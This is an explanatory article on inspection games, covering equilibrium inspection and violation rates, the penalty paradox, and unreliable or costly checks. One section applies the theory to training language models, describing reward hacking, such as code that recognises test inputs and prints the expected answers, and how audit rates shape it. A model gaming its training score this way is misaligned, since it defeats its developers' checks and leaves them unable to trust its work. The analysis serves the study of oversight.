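# Inspection games: how monitoring effort and violation rates determine each other, and what follows for overseeing trained AI models

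## Inspectors, violators and the game between them

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties, one of which checks whether the other follows a rule. The inspected party would gain by breaking the rule undetected, and the inspector has too few resources to check every time. Inspection games are part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Analysts first built these models in the early 1960s for arms control treaties. Others have since applied them to taxes, pollution, customs and train tickets, and recently to the oversight of AI models.

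In July 1997 the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that fines collected by ticket inspectors on local transport covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the complaint to show why the right number of inspectors is hard to find. If the whole network had one inspector, many passengers would ride without paying. The network would collect a lot of fines for the cost of one inspector, but it would lose fares. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay, and a large and expensive staff would collect no fines. The number of inspectors worth sending out depends on how many passengers dodge the fare, which in turn depends on the number of inspectors.

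### The payoff table

On a single trip, a passenger either pays or doesn't, and the inspector either checks or doesn't, each without knowing what the other has chosen. If the passenger pays and the inspector doesn't check, both get zero, and all other payoffs are measured from that baseline. An unchecked violation earns the passenger the gain g, here the price of the ticket. A caught violation also brings the penalty f, leaving the passenger with g − f. Every inspection costs the inspector c, the monitoring cost, whether or not it finds a violation, and each catch earns the inspector b, the catch benefit.

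As a running example, take g = 10, f = 50, c = 5 and b = 100, in arbitrary units. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic; nobody measured them.)

| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks** | Inspector: −c = −5. Inspected party: 0 | Inspector: b − c = 95. Inspected party: g − f = −40 |
| **Inspector does not check** | Inspector: 0. Inspected party: 0 | Inspector: 0. Inspected party: g = 10 |

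In Avenhaus's version, g is the fare and c is the cost of checking one passenger. The fine serves as both f and b, because the transport company receives what the fare dodger pays. Keeping f and b separate lets the model also cover cases where they differ. For a customs officer, stopping a dangerous shipment may be worth far more than the fine, and a prison sentence harms the prisoner but brings in no money.

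Avenhaus also credits the company with the fare whenever a passenger pays. We can ignore the fare when deciding only whether to check, because a check does not change what the passenger has already decided to do. But the fare matters when judging how well the inspector does overall, since inspectors usually care about violations as well as catches.

A fifth quantity, the detection probability d, is the chance that an inspection reveals an existing violation. The running example sets d = 1. When d is lower, the inspector's expected payoff from checking a violator is db − c, and the violator's is g − df. Munich's ticket inspectors had a similar problem. People who regularly rode without tickets often recognised the inspectors before the check reached them, and Avenhaus gives this as one reason the fines fell short of the costs.

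### Why no fixed pair of choices lasts

In every cell, either the passenger or the inspector would do better by switching. If the passenger pays and the inspector stays away (lower left), the passenger would gain 10 instead of 0 by keeping the money. That leads to the lower right cell, where the inspector forgoes 95 by not checking. Once the inspector checks, the passenger stands to lose 40 and would rather pay. But when the passenger pays, the inspector spends 5 on each check for nothing and would rather stay away, which leads back to the lower left cell.

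This cycle occurs only under two conditions. First, the penalty must outweigh the gain (df > g), or the passenger would dodge even with an inspector in the carriage. With f = 8 instead of 50, for instance, a dodger would still be 2 better off after paying the fine. Second, a catch must be worth more than a check costs (db > c), or the inspector would never check.

A *best response* is the choice that gives one side its best outcome against a given choice by the other. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because in each of them one side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

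The remaining option is for each side to vary its choice. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each available choice. The inspector's mixed strategy is described by one number, the inspection rate m, which is the share of occasions when the inspector checks. The inspected party's is described by the violation rate v, the share of occasions when it breaks the rule.

Each side also has a best response to the other's rate. If the inspector checks one trip in ten, dodging brings the passenger 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5 on average, so the best response is to dodge every time. If the inspector checks every second trip, dodging brings 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −15, so the best response is always to pay. For the inspector, a check brings 0.01 × 100 − 5 = −4 on average when one passenger in a hundred dodges, and 5 when one in ten does. A *mixed equilibrium* lies between these values. It is a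 pair of rates at which neither side can do better by changing its own rate. In the running example, the inspector checks one trip in five and the passenger dodges on one in twenty.

A violation rate of one in twenty can arise in two ways, as Osborne explains in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004), a textbook chapter. Each passenger may dodge the fare at random on one trip in twenty, or one passenger in twenty may dodge it on every trip while the others always pay. An inspector who meets passengers at random faces the same odds either way. Osborne also describes an equilibrium as a steady state, in which each player knows from experience how the others behave and has no wish to change. Players therefore don't need to calculate the equilibrium, but the definition doesn't guarantee that experience will lead them to it.

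The arithmetic assumes that players compare gambles by their average payoff. These payoffs need not be sums of money, so a player may still dislike risk. People do not always fit this assumption. Osborne cites experiments with hypothetical sums in which many subjects preferred $2 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $10 million, an 89% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same subjects preferred a 10% chance of $10 million to an 11% chance of $2 million. No set of payoffs can produce both preferences. Few such inconsistencies appeared in experiments with the smaller sums that researchers can afford to pay out, so the assumption is probably safer when the stakes are a train fare than when they are a ruinous fine.

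### From test bans to tax returns

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces the field to a RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), and describes it as probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Dresher considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under an agreement limiting military production, or tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. The game runs over several periods and, unlike ordinary sampling, includes an opponent who can tamper with the population to make detection less likely.

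Dresher treated one side's loss as the other's gain. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, dropped that restriction, as does the ticket table, where the inspector's 95 and the passenger's −40 do not sum to zero. Maschler also described the game in terms that apply well beyond weapons, with one player who has promised to perform a duty and another who may occasionally check. The inspector may announce a mixed strategy in advance, but the other player can hardly announce a plan to break the promise.

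*Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) reports that studies of a test ban dominated the field until about 1968. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons then became the main stimulus for research. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that treaty, compares a nuclear plant's records with the material present, and aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Measurements of nuclear material are imprecise, so a shortfall may be due to theft or only to measurement error, and modellers had to add statistics to the game. From the mid-1980s they turned to newer treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and to the apparent failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

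Civilian applications developed at the same time. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys work on auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) also lists tax audits and homeland security. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) retells Dresher's game with a customs inspector and a smuggler, then extends it to the owner of several truckloads of toxic waste. The owner can pay to dispose of each load legally, or dump it in the river for free and risk being caught if the inspector is watching that day. In the notation of the ticket table, the disposal fee is g and the loss from being caught is f.

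The economics of crime modelled the violator's choice separately. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment, as Agarwal, Lin and colleagues recount in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). The simplest version of that theory takes the level of enforcement as given. An inspection game also models the inspector, who chooses whether to check and needs a reason to do so.

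All these cases involve a rule or a promise, somebody who gains by breaking it and hides the breach, and an inspector who can verify only part of what happens. Avenhaus and Krieger use the strategic violator to distinguish inspection games from related problems. Factory quality control deals with random defects, which do not adapt to the inspection schedule. A submarine escaping a destroyer does adapt, but it breaks no agreement.

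Arms control officials have often objected to the premise that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that to show a state will comply under a given inspection scheme, one has to show that compliance is an equilibrium, and the only way to do that is to work out what the state would get by cheating.

### A trained model as the inspected party

The same table applies to a language model that writes code. Its developer trains it on a score, such as the share of automatic tests that its programs pass. The model writes many programs, and the training algorithm makes it more likely to write the kinds that scored well. The violation is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high training score without doing the intended task, for example with a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian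 and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to compression, meaning that a score is much simpler than what the developer wants, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same mark. The inspector, called the *overseer* when the inspected party is an AI model, can examine the work itself, but only some of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement, produce actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. In the table, g is the extra score that a hack brings, f is the score that training takes away when the overseer catches it, c is the effort a careful look takes, and b is the value of finding the hack.

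The inspection game applies even to a model that never thinks about getting caught. A *learned optimizer* is an AI model whose behaviour comes from training that reinforces whatever scores well. (Some writers on AI safety reserve the term for models that run their own internal search, a stronger claim that the inspection game does not need.) Suppose the overseer checks a tenth of the programs during training. With the running example's values, hacked programs score 5 points more on average than honest ones, so training tends to make hacking more common. If the overseer checks half of them, hacked programs score 15 points less, and hacking tends to become rarer. The arithmetic is the same as the fare dodger's, but it takes effect across many scored answers without anyone having to work it out. Agarwal and colleagues set up nearly the same game between a model that solves problems and a model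 that audits the solutions. By their definition, training gives a model an incentive toward a behaviour when it raises the probability of that behaviour, whether or not the model consciously reasons about rewards.

There is some evidence that training has this effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a variant trained with reinforcement learning, which works by reward. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and it doesn't show whether the exploitation came from habit or calculation. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models under random audits that affected the models only through the reward, and the models' behaviour changed with the audit rate.

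A penalty affects a model of this kind only if it lowers the training score. If an overseer catches a hacked program and deletes it but leaves the score unchanged, f is zero. The condition df > g then fails, and the cycle through the four cells stops with the model still hacking and the overseer still catching it.

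## How the violation rate and the inspection rate fix each other

An inspector would check every trip if checking had a higher average payoff than staying away, and would never check if it had a lower one. Inspectors therefore vary their choice only when both options have the same average payoff, and the same is true of passengers. These two conditions are enough to calculate both rates in the mixed equilibrium.

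### Solving for the two rates

Assume for now that a check always reveals a violation (d = 1). When passengers dodge at rate v, a check earns the inspector b − c with probability v and loses c otherwise. On average it brings

v(b − c) − (1 − v)c = vb − c.

Staying away brings zero. The inspector is indifferent when vb = c, so the equilibrium violation rate is

v* = c/b.

A passenger who dodges gets g − f with probability m and g otherwise, which averages

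m(g − f) + (1 − m)g = g − mf.

Paying brings zero, so the passenger is indifferent when mf = g, and the equilibrium inspection rate is

m* = g/f.

In the running example, v* = c/b = 5/100 = 5% and m* = g/f = 10/50 = 20%. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives the same two ratios for citizens and police and treats each as a threshold. Checking benefits the police only when the violation rate is above c/b, and complying benefits citizens only when the inspection rate is above g/f.

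Neither side's own payoffs appear in the formula for its own rate. The passenger's gain and penalty determine how often the inspector checks, and the inspector's cost and benefit determine how often the passenger dodges. Doubling each quantity in turn gives:

| | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5% | 20% |
| Penalty doubled (f = 100) | 5% | 10% |
| Gain doubled (g = 20) | 5% | 40% |
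| Monitoring cost doubled (c = 10) | 10% | 20% |
| Catch benefit doubled (b = 200) | 2.5% | 20% |

The penalty row shows the *paradox of penalties*: a higher penalty lowers the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate where it was. The last two rows are nearly as odd. One would expect more expensive checks to mean fewer checks, but in equilibrium the inspector checks just as often and finds more violations. (This holds when every check costs the same. Rising costs and unreliable checks change the formulas.)

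The inspector cannot tell in advance who is dodging, so the share of violations caught equals the inspection rate, g/f. In the running example, 1,000 trips include 50 violations, and inspectors catch 10 of them. After the penalty doubles, there are still 50 violations, but inspectors catch 5. Anyone who judged the new fine by the number of people caught might call it a success, although 45 dodgers now escape instead of 40. Total fines stay at 500 because half as many people pay twice as much. That is 10 per violation, the same as a dodger's gain, so dodging breaks even on average under either fine.

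### Becker against Tsebelis

Becker's economics of crime, which takes the level of enforcement as given, leads to a different prediction. Abdullah, in *Banking Crime Analysis and the Effectiveness of Banking Supervision*, reproduces Becker's formula for the expected utility of an offence:

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, and U converts income into utility. A person offends if EU exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With p fixed, a larger f can only make offending less attractive. In the running example, if the inspection rate stays at 20% while the fine rises from 50 to 100, dodging brings 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 on average and everybody pays.

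Raising a fine costs little compared with detecting violations. Becker therefore recommended the maximum penalty combined with the minimum effort at detection, according to the summary in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012).

The political scientist George Tsebelis objected in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) that the police choose p, and that their choice depends on how much crime there is. Someone without an umbrella deciding whether to go out when rain is likely faces a problem of decision theory, since the weather doesn't respond to their decision. Someone deciding whether to speed when the police might be patrolling is playing a game against an opponent who does respond. Tsebelis calls treating the second problem like the first the *Robinson Crusoe fallacy*, after the castaway who has only nature to deal with, and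 finds examples in writing on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations.

When the fine rises from 50 to 100, passengers stop dodging at first, as Becker would predict. Checks then find almost nobody, so inspectors cut them back until they check only one trip in ten. At that rate, a fine of 100 deters no better than a fine of 50 did at one trip in five, and dodging returns to 5%. This argument compares one equilibrium with another. Dodging may well be lower in between, for a period that depends on how quickly passengers and inspectors notice and respond, which the formulas leave out.

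The same result holds for any payoffs under which the police prefer to enforce against offenders and not against others, and people prefer to offend exactly when nobody enforces (Tsebelis, 1990). In general, the violation rate is the inspector's loss from a needless check divided by the sum of that loss and the net gain from a justified check. In the running example that is 5/(5 + 95), or 5% again. The formula does not include the offender's punishment. Tsebelis's *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* concludes that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs of the police, which in the notation here means a lower c or a higher b.

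Tsebelis and Becker agree that a higher penalty allows the authorities to inspect less, but they disagree about whether it also reduces offending. Tsebelis was not the first to model enforcement this way, since Spengler credits Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde with a similar 1986 model of tax evasion.

### Objections to the paradox

The paradox applies only while the equilibrium is mixed. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named it the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and argued that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. When both sides move at once, they found, it holds only for discrete choices and sufficiently small changes in payoffs. In the fare example, raising the fine from 8, which deters nobody, to 50 cuts the violation rate from 100% to 5%, but raising it from 50 to 100 leaves the rate at 5%. Penalties therefore matter a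 great deal up to the point where they outweigh the gain from violating, and Tsebelis's result concerns increases beyond that point.

Two other critics challenged the model in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), a published exchange with Tsebelis. William Bianco argued for a repeated game rather than a single encounter. Repetition could matter because an inspector might accept some unprofitable checks now to discourage violations later. Peter Ordeshook argued that two players are too few and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Tsebelis defended the original analysis in the exchange, and later, in *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993), obtained the same result from two more models, one in which each side lacks some information about the other and one with more than two strategies.

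Those models extend the paradox to other games between police and public, but adding a third player can overturn it. Spengler's game has a briber, an official who may or may not reciprocate, and an inspector. The inspector's indifference now fixes a combination of two rates, how often people offer bribes and how often officials reciprocate, instead of a single violation rate. Penalties can change one rate relative to the other.

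Suppose that checking is worth 95 to the inspector when an official has honoured a bribe, 45 when somebody has only offered one, and −5 when there is no bribe. (These numbers are made up; Spengler's model is algebraic.) If officials honour half of all bribes, the inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking when people offer bribes on 6.7% of occasions, so 3.3% of occasions end in a completed deal. If officials honour 80% of bribes, the inspector is indifferent when people offer them less often, on 5.6% of occasions, but the share of occasions that end in a completed deal rises to 4.4%.

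In this game, a higher penalty on bribers leads officials to honour more bribes in equilibrium, because people would otherwise stop offering them. A higher penalty on officials for returning the favour has the opposite effect. It lets the inspector check less often, which makes bribery more attractive, so the briber is indifferent again only when officials honour fewer bribes. Completed corruption therefore falls.

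The most direct objection to the ticket example is that a transport company may keep the fines it collects. The example assumes that the penalty can double without making a catch more valuable to the inspector. If the company keeps the fines, a higher fine also increases its reward for catching a violator, and this lowers the violation rate. With b = f = 50, the violation rate is 5/50 = 10% and the inspection rate is 20%. Doubling the fine lowers the violation rate to 5/100 = 5% and the inspection rate to 10%.

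Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, find the same effect in a model of tax evasion, where the revenue agency collects both the unpaid tax and the fine. They also say that the payoffs of offender and enforcer can never be independent. That seems too strong, because a longer prison sentence needn't make an arrest worth more to a police officer.

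Harsher punishment may even make enforcement less attractive. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) split the payoffs into their components, rebuilt the game using empirical studies, and concluded that severity may affect offending after all. The payoff table, as Abdullah reproduces it, includes the enforcer's cost of delivering a sentence. Solving it gives an offending rate of c/(b − s), where b is the benefit of enforcing the law against an offender and s is the sentencing cost. The offender's suffering from the punishment still cancels out.

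Severity can therefore change the offending rate only through the enforcer's side, in either direction. If a harsher sentence makes enforcement more valuable, b rises and offending falls. If it only costs more to carry out, offending rises. In the running example, raising s from 0 to 50 doubles the rate from 5% to 10%. Pradiptyo found the effect of severity less certain than that of crime prevention programmes, and this conclusion holds only while the authority keeps enforcement at the same level. This condition brings the argument close to Becker's, because Tsebelis's objection was about how enforcement responds.

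One piece of Tsebelis's advice holds in all these variants, that rewarding inspectors better reduces violations. But the economist Luciano Andreozzi found in 2004 that stronger incentives to enforce the law make violations more frequent under *inspector leadership*, where the inspector first announces an inspection rate and is bound to carry it out. Chiarini and Marzano also note this change of assumption.

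The running example shows one way such a reversal can happen. Suppose each dodged fare costs the transport company 10, whether or not an inspector catches the dodger. If the company announces an inspection rate just above 20%, everybody pays and its only expense is the checks, about 1 per trip. At a rate just below 20%, everybody dodges, and the company loses 10 per trip in fares but catches about a fifth of its passengers.

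- When a catch is worth 40, letting people dodge brings 0.2 × 35 − 10 = −3 per trip. Deterrence costs only 1, so the company deters.
- When a catch is worth 100, letting people dodge brings 0.2 × 95 − 10 = 9 per trip, and the company does better by leaving the door open.

When the inspector leads, raising the catch benefit from 40 to 100 thus raises the violation rate from zero to 100%. When both sides choose at once, the same increase lowers the rate from 12.5% to 5%, because the inspector can respond to violations but cannot encourage them. An inspector who leads can set the violation rate, and may want some violations if it profits from catching them. In this example, that incentive disappears if each violation costs the company more than 20.

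### Rates when nobody rolls dice

When inspectors check 20% of trips, a passenger does equally well by always paying, always dodging or anything in between. Nothing in the passenger's own payoffs favours the equilibrium rate of dodging on one trip in twenty. Chiarini and Marzano make the same objection to the tax game, where each side seems to randomise only to keep the other indifferent and has no obvious reason to want that.

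Players in a mixed equilibrium don't have to randomise. Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, points out that their actions only have to seem random to the other players. The captain of an American football team could decide whether to pass or run by checking whether the time left on the clock is odd or even. If the defence can't see the pattern, it faces the same odds as if the captain had thrown dice.

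The game theorist John Harsanyi gave a more general answer in 1973, now called the *purification theorem*. Real people's payoffs differ a little, and each person knows their own payoffs better than anyone else's. Almost everyone then has a definite best choice, and the mixture appears only in the population as a whole. As the differences shrink, the frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium. (The theorem covers nearly all games of this kind, though some unusual ones fall outside it.)

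Suppose that the gain from dodging is not exactly 10 for everybody. It varies evenly between 9.5 and 10.5, perhaps because some people mind cheating more than others. The cost of a check likewise varies evenly between 4.5 and 5.5 from one inspector to another. A passenger dodges if their own gain exceeds m × 50, and an inspector checks if their own cost is below v × 100. The shares who do so must in turn produce the same v and m:

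v = 10.5 − 50m and m = 100v − 4.5.

The solution is v ≈ 4.7% and m ≈ 20.9%. Passengers whose gain is above about 10.45 always dodge, and the others always pay. Inspectors whose cost is below about 4.71 always check, and the others never do. If the spread is a tenth as wide, the rates become 4.97% and 20.1%, close to the 5% and 20% of the original formulas.

Chiarini and Marzano apply the same idea to taxes. A taxpayer may privately estimate how likely the authorities are to enforce a penalty in full, given appeals and discounts for settling, and the revenue agency knows its own costs best. They argue that Tsebelis's picture of randomising offenders is therefore misleading. But purification reproduces the frequencies of the mixed equilibrium, so on its own it does little to restore the deterrent effect of penalties. In the example with varied passengers and inspectors, doubling the fine lowers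 the violation rate only from 4.7% to 4.6%. The effect would be larger if inspectors' costs differed widely, because a lower inspection rate would leave the checking to the inspectors with the lowest costs. In Chiarini and Marzano's own tax model, deterrence is restored because the fine goes to the agency.

Purification also separates individual behaviour from population behaviour. In one version of Rasmusen's football game, the captain may be jealous of the attention that pass receivers get, and so dislike passing. If the defence knows how jealous the captain is, the captain passes as often as before, 4 times in 15, and the defence guards less against the pass. If the defence thinks there is an even chance that the captain is jealous, a jealous captain never passes and the other kind passes 8 times in 15, so the average is still 4 in 15. Comparing the two kinds of captain would correctly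 show that dislike of passing reduces passing, even though the overall rate hasn't changed. Similarly, evidence that people who face heavier penalties offend less doesn't by itself refute the paradox.

If the rates are read as shares of a population, chance alone may eliminate one kind of behaviour when the population is small. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated citizens and inspectors who compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer and sometimes copy a peer who did better. In a finite group, this continues until all the citizens behave alike and so do all the inspectors. High penalties made crime likely to die out, which restored their deterrent effect. Light penalties, close to the gain from crime, also suppressed it, and crime was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties.

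When inspectors were extremely scarce, g and f stopped mattering again, and the outcome depended on whether crime started above or below c/b. If it started below, it eventually took over. This fits their equations, in which a small group of inspectors changes much faster than the citizens do. Inspectors who meet little crime soon all stop checking, and then nothing deters the citizens from crime.

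These results assume that people only copy each other, though. Once the last offender stops, nobody is left to imitate and crime cannot return, but a real passenger can think of not buying a ticket without seeing anyone else do it.

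## What dearer and less reliable inspection does to both rates

Ticket inspection can become harder in several ways. Wages may rise, so each check costs more. Forged tickets may improve, so inspectors miss more of the people who haven't paid. Or the cheap checks may run out, so each further check costs more than the last. An overseer of an AI model may face all three problems at once. They can all look like rising monitoring costs, but they change the equilibrium rates differently.

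Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, solve the game for inspections that can miss a violation. In the notation of the ticket table, a check now brings the inspector vdb − c on average, and dodging brings the passenger g − mdf. Setting both to zero gives

v* = c/(db) and m* = g/(df).

In their game, a caught violator forfeits the gain and pays a fine to the inspector, so f and b both equal the gain plus the fine. The worked cases below are original calculations from these formulas.

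### When each check costs more

With an imperfect check, too, doubling the monitoring cost doubles violations and leaves the inspection rate alone. In the running example, inspectors do cut back at first, but at any inspection rate below 20% dodging is profitable, so it spreads until checks are worth their new price. Per 1,000 trips, the inspectors end up spending 2,000 on checks instead of 1,000. (With a fixed budget they couldn't, and the game would be a different one.)

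Violations keep rising with c. At c = 99, inspectors still check one trip in five, and 99% of passengers dodge. Above 100, a check costs more than even a certain catch is worth, so inspectors stop checking and everybody dodges. In general, inspection breaks down when c exceeds db. The inspection rate does not fall beforehand, so it cannot be used to predict the breakdown. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, proves that fines then have no effect on either side, however high they are.

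The steady inspection rate depends on there being only one kind of violation. Franckx's model lets people choose among several levels of compliance, such as how much to spend on pollution control, and makes a worse breach more valuable to catch. Suppose a factory can install a full filter, save 4 with a partial one, or save 10 with none. The penalties are 16 for a partial filter and 50 for none, and catching these breaches is worth 30 and 100 to the inspector. Franckx's conditions, applied to these invented numbers, give two quite different equilibria:

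- When a check costs 5, 17% of factories have a partial filter and the rest comply. The inspector checks 25% of them.
- When a check costs 40, no factory complies. A partial filter is the choice of 86%, and 14% have no filter. The inspector checks 18%.

When a check costs 40, catching a factory with a partial filter is worth less to the inspector than the check costs. The inspector checks only because some factories have no filter, and does so too rarely to make a full filter worth buying. More expensive checks can therefore make violations more severe as well as more frequent, and here they also lower the inspection rate.

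### When each check finds less

If a check still costs 5 but the detection probability halves to 0.5, the violation rate becomes 5/(0.5 × 100) = 10%, and the inspection rate becomes 10/(0.5 × 50) = 40%. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging only when a dodger's risk of being caught, m × d, equals g/f, or 20%. Inspectors therefore have to check twice as often to keep the risk at that level when each check is half as likely to catch a dodger.

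| Per 1,000 trips | d = 1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 200 | 400 |
| Violations | 50 | 100 |
| Violations caught | 10 | 20 |
| Violations that escape | 40 | 80 |
| Share of violations caught | 20% | 20% |
| Share of checks that find a violation | 5% | 5% |

The last row matters in practice, because it is the figure that inspectors can read from their own records. It equals v × d, which in equilibrium is always c/b. A test that has lost half its power therefore leaves the hit rate unchanged, and the total number of catches goes up. (The formulas also treat d as fixed, although human reviewers may miss more violations when violations are rare.)

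The violation rate v* equals (c/d)/b, so it depends on the cost of a check divided by its detection probability. If a glance at a ticket costs 2 and detects a fare dodger half the time, this ratio is 4, compared with 5 for the full check. Glancing would lower the violation rate to 4%, but inspectors would have to glance at 40% of passengers.

A low price cannot make up for very low reliability, though. A check that costs 0.2 and catches one dodger in ten has a ratio of only 2, which suggests a violation rate of 2%. But the formula for m* gives an inspection rate of 200%. Even if inspectors checked every trip, dodging would still bring 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5, so everybody would dodge. This is the other breakdown point, where g exceeds df and even constant inspection deters nobody.

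In the running example, deterrence fails when d drops below g/f = 20%. Before that point, the two rates change very differently than they do when costs rise. As d falls from 100% to 20%, the inspection rate climbs from 20% to 100%, while violations rise only from 5% to 25%. Just below 20%, violations jump from 25% to 100% because inspectors are already checking everyone and can't check more. They keep checking everyone because catching even a tenth of all passengers more than covers the cost. Franckx also describes equilibria in which people break the rule despite certain inspection, because breaking it is the cheapest option even with the fine included. Inspection stops only when d falls below c/b = 5%.

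Avenhaus derives the same threshold for arms control, as the highest probability of missing a violation that still deters cheating. For a state that would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught, that probability is 40/(40 + 10) = 80%. Because Avenhaus leaves out the cost of inspecting, the inspector has no reason to stay away, and a miss rate below 80% leads to full compliance instead of a mixed equilibrium.

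### When each further check costs more than the last

Both formulas so far assume that the thousandth check costs as much as the first. Often it won't. Inspectors may begin with busy stations near their office, then need overtime, then travel to distant lines. Let C(m) be the total cost, per trip, of inspecting at rate m, and let C′(m) be the marginal cost, meaning the cost of raising that rate slightly. The inspector now chooses m to make vmdb − C(m) as large as possible, which means adding checks until C′(m) = vdb. Passengers are still indifferent only at m* = g/(df). Together these conditions give

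v* = C′(m*)/(db).

Kolokoltsov and colleagues prove this for a large population whose members copy others who do better, and show that the population returns to these rates after a small disturbance. They call the solution essentially the same as the one with constant costs, because C′(m*) takes the place of c. The algebra matches, but C′(m*) depends on the inspection rate, which in turn depends on the gain, the penalty and the detection probability. All three can now change the violation rate through the inspector's costs.

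Suppose C′(m) = 25m, so that the first check is almost free and the last costs 25. (This would happen if inspectors' costs per check were spread evenly between 0 and 25 and the cheapest inspectors went first.) At an inspection rate of 20%, the next check costs 5 and the violation rate is 5%, as in the running example. Doubling the fine to 100 lowers the inspection rate to 10%, where the next check costs 2.5 and the violation rate is 2.5%. The paradox of penalties disappears because a higher penalty lets inspectors drop their most expensive checks, and the cheaper ones that remain are worth making even when violations are rarer.

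Lower reliability increases violations more than it did under constant costs. If the detection probability d falls from 1 to 0.5, inspectors have to check 40% of trips, and at that level the next check costs 10. Each check is also half as likely to catch a violation, so the violation rate rises to 10/(0.5 × 100) = 20%, four times what it was.

A more general cost schedule shows what the paradox depends on. If C′(m) = k·mⁿ, then

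v* = k·gⁿ/(b·fⁿ·dⁿ⁺¹).

With n = 0, every check costs k and the penalty drops out, which is Tsebelis's result. With n = 1, doubling the penalty halves violations. With n = 2 it cuts them to a quarter, and halving d multiplies them by eight. The paradox of penalties is therefore the special case in which the cost per check is constant. (This derivation is original, as is the next one.)

The paradox returns when each further check costs less than the last, for example because most of the expense lies in sending out a team. Inspectors then do best by checking everybody or nobody, and in equilibrium they check everybody on a fifth of days, chosen at random. Each full day of checks costs the same as any other, so the falling cost of individual checks doesn't reverse the effect.

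When marginal cost rises with the inspection rate, the inspector also has a single best rate, though passengers are still indifferent in equilibrium between complying and violating. With a constant marginal cost of 5, every inspection rate is equally good for the inspector at the equilibrium violation rate. With C′(m) = 25m, the best rate is four times the violation rate, until violations reach 25% and inspectors check everybody. Kolokoltsov and colleagues find the same kind of proportional response when total cost rises with the square of the inspection rate.

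A rising marginal cost of inspection helps resolve the dispute over whether penalties matter. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that they do when both sides choose along a continuum. They compared all-or-nothing choices to a shopper who can buy only fifty apples or none. That shopper may still buy none after a price cut, but might have bought two or three if apples were sold singly. According to Franckx, Tsebelis replied that their result came from non-linear payoffs. A rising marginal cost makes payoffs non-linear, so each position can be right for its own model. Deciding which model fits a case is partly a matter of measuring whether each further check costs more than the last. The cost probably stays about the same for an inspector walking through a full carriage, but it probably rises for a tax office with only a few specialists in offshore trusts.

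### Accusing the innocent

So far a check has never harmed an honest passenger. Suppose instead that checking an honest passenger leads to a false accusation with probability α. The passenger loses h, and the inspector loses e in complaints and apologies. Complying now brings the passenger −mαh instead of zero, and a check of an honest passenger costs the inspector c + αe on average. The indifference conditions become

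m* = g/(df − αh) and v* = (c + αe)/(db + αe).

If α = 10%, h = 20 and e = 50, with everything else as in the running example, the inspection rate rises slightly, to 20.8%, because honesty has become less attractive and more inspection is needed to deter violations. The violation rate nearly doubles, to 9.5%, because the inspector now has another reason not to check.

These formulas extend one that Avenhaus derives without inspection costs. Making inspection free would not end violations as long as false alarms are possible. With c = 0, the violation rate in the example is still 4.8%. If the inspected party always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, and the inspector would do better to stop.

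The next table lists the cases, using the running example's values except where a row shows a different one. Rows marked "rising cost" use C′(m) = 25m.

| Case | Violation rate | Inspection rate | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cost, c = 5 | c/(db) = 5% | g/(df) = 20% | 20% |
| Constant cost, c doubled | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Constant cost, d halved | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Constant cost, f doubled | 5% | 10% | 10% |
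| Rising cost | C′(m*)/(db) = 5% | g/(df) = 20% | 20% |
| Rising cost, schedule doubled to 50m | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Rising cost, d halved | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Rising cost, f doubled | 2.5% | 10% | 10% |
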